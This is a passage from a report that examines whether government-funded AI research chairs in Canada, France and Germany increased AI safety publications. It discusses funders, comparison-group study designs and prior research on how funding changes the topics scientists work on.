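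AI companies also hired safety researchers and published with academics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found authors from Google DeepMind on 107 of about 2,300 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. DeepMind's researchers led only 42 of their 107 papers, so they often joined projects led by people elsewhere. A paper written jointly with a company can raise a country's total even if the company supplied the model, the computing time and the original idea.

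Private donors also paid for university research. The largest is Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, which is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund had ten such mentions and the Future of Life Institute eight. Acknowledgements don't usually state amounts, so a grant for a whole laboratory looks the same as one for a single student. They also omit indirect support, such as Open Philanthropy's fellowship for Maksym Andriushchenko's doctorate.

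However, donors and specialist organisations can't explain most of the recent growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Both figures are too low because the search covered a fixed list of names and missed some links, but the fall is large. Most of the new papers came from researchers outside the established safety community. An open chair might help these researchers change subject, but they are also the most likely to have followed the rest of the field.

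Mila in Montreal led 46 of the papers, about as many as DeepMind. This comparison slightly favours Mila, because the classifier credited non-profit institutes with leading a paper more readily than companies. The count still suggests that a lot of safety research happens there. But Yoshua Bengio's change of subject, private grants and the chairs all affected Mila during the same years, which makes the chairs' effect hard to isolate.

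The Technical University of Munich is a similar case. It has 340 papers in ETO's count and is the only university from the four chair countries among the ten most productive organisations, but its four Humboldt Professors for AI are only a small part of its AI faculty.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The best way to separate the chairs from these other causes is to compare holders with similar professors who had no chair, before and after the awards. Let *H*₀ and *H*₁ be the share of safety papers among the holders' publications before and after, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ the same shares for the others. The estimated effect is

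(*H*₁ − *H*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀).

In an invented example, the share of papers on AI safety rises from 2% to 8% among 100 chair holders and from 2% to 7% among 100 similar professors. Five of the six percentage points gained by the holders would probably have come anyway, so the programme accounts for at most one. If the holders publish 1,000 papers a year, that is ten papers, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 60.

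The estimate is "at most" one point because juries may have picked people who were already turning to safety, in which case some of that point would have come without the chairs. But if chair holders persuaded their colleagues to work on safety, the programme would also have raised the comparison group's share, and the estimate would be too low.

The result would also be uncertain. With 1,000 papers per group in each period, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Five times as many papers would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. The actual margin would be larger, because one professor who switches to safety may write a dozen papers on it. A comparison of this size could detect a large effect, but not a one-point effect.

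The choice of comparison group matters most. France's ANR probably has the best one in its files, the 130 applicants for individual chairs whom its jury scored and rejected. Those just below the cut-off should have been almost as good as those just above it, and just as interested in a chair.

Canada has no comparable pool, because institutes nominate candidates privately, but it has appointed chairs in stages since 2018. Professors who won a chair in 2025 could therefore serve as the comparison group for those who won one in 2018, if the comparison used only papers from before 2025. This would work less well for the most recent appointees, many of whom came from other fields.

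German tenure-track professors are harder to study because many had published little before they were appointed. One could compare them with other new computer science professors, but not with their own earlier records. For professors recruited from abroad, one would also have to estimate what they would have written at their old university, to avoid crediting the programme with work they would have done anyway.

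### Evaluations of other chairs

Neither Canada's evaluations of its AI chairs nor the French audits included a comparison group of this kind. Economists have made such comparisons for older chair programmes, but they measured how much the chairholders published rather than what they wrote about.

Mirnezami and Beaudry (2016), in *The Effect of Holding a Research Chair on Scientists' Productivity*, combined records of grants and journal articles for university researchers in Quebec. They matched each chair holder with a researcher of the same gender, in the same field and with about the same amount of funding. Holding a chair was associated with publishing more before matching, but only the Canada Research Chairs still had a significant positive effect afterwards. Chairs from industry and the federal research councils had no significant positive effect after matching. The Canada Research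 Chairs are a federal programme for all subjects and are separate from the AI chairs.

This is a reason not to compare chair holders with average professors. Mirnezami and Beaudry matched people with equal funding, so they tested the effect of things like prestige and contacts, but not of the money itself. An evaluation of AI chairs would instead have to match people on their funding before the award, because the extra money is much of what the programme provides.

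*Does massive funding support of researchers work?* (Fedderke and Goldschmidt, 2015) compared holders of South African research chairs with researchers of similar standing who had not received the funding. The holders did only moderately better, and the gain depended heavily on how good they were to begin with. A working-paper version added that each extra unit of output cost enough to raise doubts about the whole funding model.

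Chairs could also affect people who don't hold one. In a draft paper on academic hiring, Creanza found that research groups became more productive after recruiting very productive scholars. Most of the gain came from the recruits' own work and from other strong researchers joining, with little sign that existing members improved. If AI is similar, a university that recruits a robustness specialist would gain that person's papers and perhaps a few more specialists, but its other professors probably wouldn't publish more. They might still change research topics, which the study did not measure.

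### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The closest evidence on scientists changing subjects comes from American medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main American funder, offered grants for subjects it had chosen. He compared each of 453 such calls for applications with the earlier publications of possible applicants.

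The method works because scientists' choices about which grants to apply for show how much money it takes to get them to change subject. A heart researcher who applies for a grant on heart disease gives up little. If she applies for one on kidney disease, the money must make up for the time she will spend learning the subject. Myers looked at how much further from their usual work scientists were willing to go when a call offered more money, and used this to estimate how much grant money a given change of subject requires. He also had to allow for competition, since a bigger grant attracts more applicants and gives each a smaller chance of winning.

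Myers concluded that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an earlier version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million.

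The average Canadian AI chair, at 114,000 Canadian dollars a year, is far too small to pay for such a move. Among the German, French and Canadian awards, only the largest Humboldt Professorships, at €1 million a year, come close. An open chair also pays its holder the same whether or not she changes subject. If the medical figures applied to AI, one would expect nearly all chair holders to continue their existing research, and the few who switched to have other reasons.

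The exact price probably doesn't apply to machine learning. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different training, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code. The Alignment Project's grants, which averaged £450,000 each, were enough to draw in several people from outside the field, though some may already have been planning to switch. Research that requires training the largest models would cost much more.

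The general lesson that targeted money first attracts people whose work is already close to the subject seems more likely to hold. For alignment, these would include robustness researchers. But Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost.

The length of an award also matters. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how they would change their research if they received a hypothetical grant, whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made academics less concerned with speed. This suggests that a five-year Canadian chair could encourage an established professor to try alignment, while a German junior professor facing a tenure decision might stay with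 a less risky subject. However, the grants were hypothetical, and academics may take fewer risks with real ones.

### Gaps in the data

Labelling the papers is no longer the main obstacle to a proper comparison, because CSET, the Georgetown centre behind ETO, has published its safety classifier's results for individual papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research. Anyone with a list of chair holders and a comparison group could look up the results for their papers. The classifier's broad definition of safety would still be a problem, because a professor who moved from research on bias to research on alignment would show no change.

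Complete lists of holders are harder to get, especially for Germany, and Canada's current list leaves out people who have moved away. If safety researchers are more likely than others to leave for companies, a study of current holders would underestimate how many the programme has supported. A study using an outdated list could credit Canada with papers that a former holder wrote elsewhere.

Conference counts also miss much of the narrow field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found only nine papers on control, research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Much of this work appears in workshops, reports and online posts. The counts leave out journal articles too, including Yarin Gal's on detecting hallucinations.

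Joint posts make the national figures harder to interpret. ETO counts a paper once for each country where an author lists an employer. If David Duvenaud listed both Toronto and Anthropic on a paper, it would count for Canada and the United States, regardless of who paid for the work. A researcher could divide the credit between employers, but any formula would rest on a guess about who made the work possible.

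Finally, many of the chairs are too new for publication data to show their effect. Germany reached 150 professors in 2023, ETO's figures end in 2024, and data for the most recent years are always incomplete. A professor who arrived in 2022 and hired her first doctoral students a year later may not see them finish before 2027. For many German professors, a study today would mostly measure papers they began before taking up their posts.
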